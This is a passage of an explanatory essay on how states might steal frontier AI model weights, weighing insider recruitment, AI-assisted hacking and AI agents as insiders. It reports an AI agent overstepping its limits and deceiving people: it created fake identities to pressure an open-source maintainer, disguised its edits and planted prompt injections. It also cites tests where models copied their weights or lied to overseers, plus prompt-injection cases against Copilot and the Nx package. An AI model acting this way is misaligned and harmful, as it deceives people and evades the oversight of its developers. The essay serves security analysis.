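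The XZ Utils backdoor resembles candidate placement. Jia Tan earned authority over the project through more than two years of work, without passing a background check or appearing in person. The attack on other people's computers would then have been entirely remote. The operation required no recruiter in the country and no employee willing to betray anyone, though a sceptic could still count it as a human operation because it depended on trust.

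Two years later an AI agent tried a cruder version of the same thing. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was testing seven models on two simulated networks in July 2026, with internet access and with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. In ten of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

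In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project to solve its task. It researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security team discovered the activity after noticing traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

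AISI found no resulting harm and warned against reading too much into a few events under unusual conditions. Some tasks contained mistakes that made the agents think they couldn't succeed within the rules, although agents sometimes behaved this way even with proper instructions. It is also unclear whether Mythos 5 understood that the people were real, according to the technical report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. AISI plans a third-party review by METR but declined interview requests from Scientific American, so most of what is publicly known comes from AISI itself.

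The incident shows that a model can devise and attempt this kind of deception without being asked, but not that the deception works. It lasted four days at most, while Jia Tan spent years earning trust. An AI could perhaps keep up the effort for as long if a state kept it running, and current models are good at writing useful code for projects. An intelligence service could then try to build trust with dozens of projects at once and see which ones accepted its contributors.

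However, maintainers now know about the XZ Utils backdoor, and some distrust code from unfamiliar accounts. An AI developer can also delay updates, check them in a separate environment and keep outside code away from the systems that hold weights. A successful backdoor in an open-source tool would still be only the first step towards stealing the weights.

### What AI could change

The table rates four ways AI might help a human-enabled operation. "Shown" means someone has publicly documented it, "plausible" means it follows from abilities models already have, and "speculative" means it needs conditions nobody has publicly demonstrated.

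| Possible change | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting stolen material faster | Shown, if Anthropic's account is right | Claude reportedly sorted stolen data by its intelligence value in the 2025 campaign |
| Asking less skill of the insider | Plausible | AI can do much of the technical work, but no public case pairs it with a recruited employee |
| Maintaining false contributors for years | Plausible | Mythos 5 invented identities, but failed within days |
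| Exploring an isolated network without outside contact | Speculative | Models can explore unfamiliar networks in tests, but not on computing power hidden inside a guarded site |

Needing a less skilled insider could matter most, because it increases the number of people worth recruiting. Suppose 20 employees can read the weights and another 300 can only connect to the research network. If each has a 1% chance of being willing to help, the chance that at least one is willing is 18% among the 20 and 95% among the 300.

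A helper from the larger group is less useful because someone or something else still has to get from the network to the weights. Suppose a thief has a 50% chance of success with a willing person from the small group and a 10% chance with one from the large group. The overall chances are then almost equal, at about 9% and 10%. If AI raises the 10% to 30%, the overall chance through the large group rises to 29%. These numbers are illustrative and leave out the difficulty of finding the willing person, but they show why restricting access to 20 people protects a developer less if software can get from an ordinary account to the weights.

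AI can also help by sorting through documents. A thief can recognise a file of weights by its size, but may have to read thousands of documents to learn where copies are, who controls the keys and which system is least protected. Doing this by hand might require an insider to keep a connection open for weeks. If AI does it in hours, the insider is less likely to be discovered.

AI would be harder to use in software on an isolated network. Stuxnet could run without outside control because its developers knew in advance which equipment to target, reportedly with help from the mole. An AI agent might identify the equipment once inside, so the service would need less information beforehand. But a capable model needs a lot of computing power. Even at four bits per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up 500 gigabytes, far too much for a small hidden device. A smaller model could run on a laptop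 but would be less skilled.

Unlike a power plant or bank, an AI data centre has plenty of chips suitable for running a large model, so malware might in theory run one there. But the operator monitors those chips closely because they are so expensive. And if the site uses hardware to limit outgoing data, the AI agent would still need a person to carry the weights out.

### A fictional theft

In *AI 2027*, the scenario that Dean's security forecast supports, China combines remote intrusion with insider access to steal a model from OpenBrain, a fictional American company, in early 2027. An insider, who may be willing, coerced or unaware, supplies administrator access, and the attackers copy the weights in pieces from many servers in under two hours. An AI system monitoring the company's traffic detects the unusual transfer, but too late to prevent the theft.

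A scenario can show what such a theft would depend on, but it isn't evidence that the theft would work, because its events are invented. Copying two terabytes in two hours requires about 2.2 gigabits a second of outgoing capacity. The insider's access would therefore have been much less useful at a company with strict limits on outgoing data. Under RAND's SL4 limit, the same transfer would take 20 years.

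### The person as the scarce part

A sceptic can accept that intelligence services combine methods and still think AI changes little. If an operation can't start without a person, its chance of success can't exceed the chance of getting that person. A service with a 10% chance of recruiting someone useful has at most a 10% chance of stealing the weights this way, even with perfect software.

Combined operations also have more ways to go wrong. An operation with six steps, each 90% likely to work, succeeds only 53% of the time. If each step also carries a 5% risk of detection, the defender has a 26% chance of detecting at least one. Known cases fit this pattern. Dutch counter-intelligence noticed the team in The Hague two days before it parked beside its target, and a half-second delay exposed the XZ backdoor. Kaspersky concluded that Stuxnet's creators lost control of it, and that it infected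 hundreds of thousands of computers besides its intended targets.

Those examples are partly misleading, since an operation that nobody noticed wouldn't be among them. Stuxnet also did its damage before anyone found it, and de Volkskrant didn't name the alleged agent until 2024. Detecting a theft afterward is of little use to a developer, who can't take back a copy of the weights.

The sceptic's reply also conflicts with the claim that hacking barely matters, which assumes that a state is good at recruiting people or reaching machines. If it is, people aren't especially scarce, and under the successive-steps model AI matters more. Suppose AI raises the chance of completing the technical steps from 10% to 50%. A service with a 20% chance of getting a helper gains eight percentage points in its overall chance of success, while one with an 80% chance gains 32. When the two routes were separate,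 by contrast, a state that could usually succeed through people gained little from better hacking.

AI cyber advances matter less if a recruited insider can steal the weights alone, but good security makes such insiders rarer. The case for doubting that these advances matter is therefore strongest where insiders have the most freedom, which is also where a developer could most easily restrict them.

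AI also helps defend against combined operations. A system that compares badge records, log-ins and network traffic might detect that an employee's account is active while the employee is abroad. This would be more useful against a theft that takes several steps than against a person who copies files they normally use. But the defender has to combine those records in advance, and in many companies different teams keep them.

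### AI agents as insiders

The analysis so far assumes that only people have authorised access, but frontier developers now also give it to AI agents, which write code, run experiments and check for security problems. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the insider threats that signatories should guard against include models copying themselves out or sabotaging work. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) that models inside a company, and the employees who use them, often have access to training systems, security controls and weights.

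Developers usually use their newest models internally before releasing them. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to Delaney and colleagues. The most capable agents may therefore have privileged access when few outsiders have examined them.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) argues that governments should treat such models much as they treat staff with security clearances. It goes too far in calling the risk from a model "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from a person with the same access. An agent can't carry a drive out of the building, has no relatives whom a foreign service could threaten, and can have its every action recorded. But a company may run thousands of copies of one model, and a trick that works on one copy will probably work on others, whereas human employees don't share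 a single weakness in this way.

One way an agent could help a thief is by acting against its developer on its own initiative, which is the situation Pistillo and colleagues mainly discuss. They list tests in which models tried to copy their own weights, lied to their overseers or sought access they weren't supposed to have, but acknowledge that behaviour in artificial tests may not carry over to real use. Even if an agent did copy its weights out of the developer's systems, it wouldn't necessarily deliver them to a foreign state.

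For state theft, the more direct danger is that an outsider takes control of an AI agent that is otherwise working properly. Agents read emails, web pages and code written by strangers, and may follow instructions hidden in them, an attack called prompt injection. Mythos 5 attempted this during the AISI incident by planting instructions for other AI systems to find. An intelligence service that succeeded would gain some of an insider's access without recruiting anyone.

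There is fairly strong evidence that outsiders can subvert AI agents in ordinary software. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak information from a company's files, without the recipient clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected. Two months later, attackers altered Nx, a popular programming package, so that it used AI tools already installed on developers' computers to look for passwords and other secrets. The tools had access that the developers had given them for legitimate work. Researchers found thousands of stolen credentials online.

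The evidence is much weaker for frontier weights. No public case shows a foreign service using a developer's own AI agent to steal them, and the public doesn't know what access each company gives its agents. An agent that writes code inside a restricted environment may have no way to read the weights of the model it runs on. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers report what they allow their agents to do and how they monitor them, which would make the risk easier to judge from outside.

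A more speculative danger is an AI agent that someone has corrupted before it starts work. *AI Integrity*, the study of model sabotage mentioned earlier, considers attackers who secretly change how a model behaves. An intelligence service that did this at a developer would have something like an insider in every team that used the model. But it would first need access to the training process or data, which might itself require a human insider or a break-in.

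Agents can also weaken controls that a developer designed for people. In the earlier example of ten employees with access, requiring two willing people cut the chance of theft from 18% to about 2%. If an AI agent can give the second approval and an outsider can trick that agent half the time, one willing employee may be enough, and the chance rises to about 10%. The developer can prevent this by requiring a second human to approve access to the weights, and by making agents use the same copy-resistant interfaces as its researchers.
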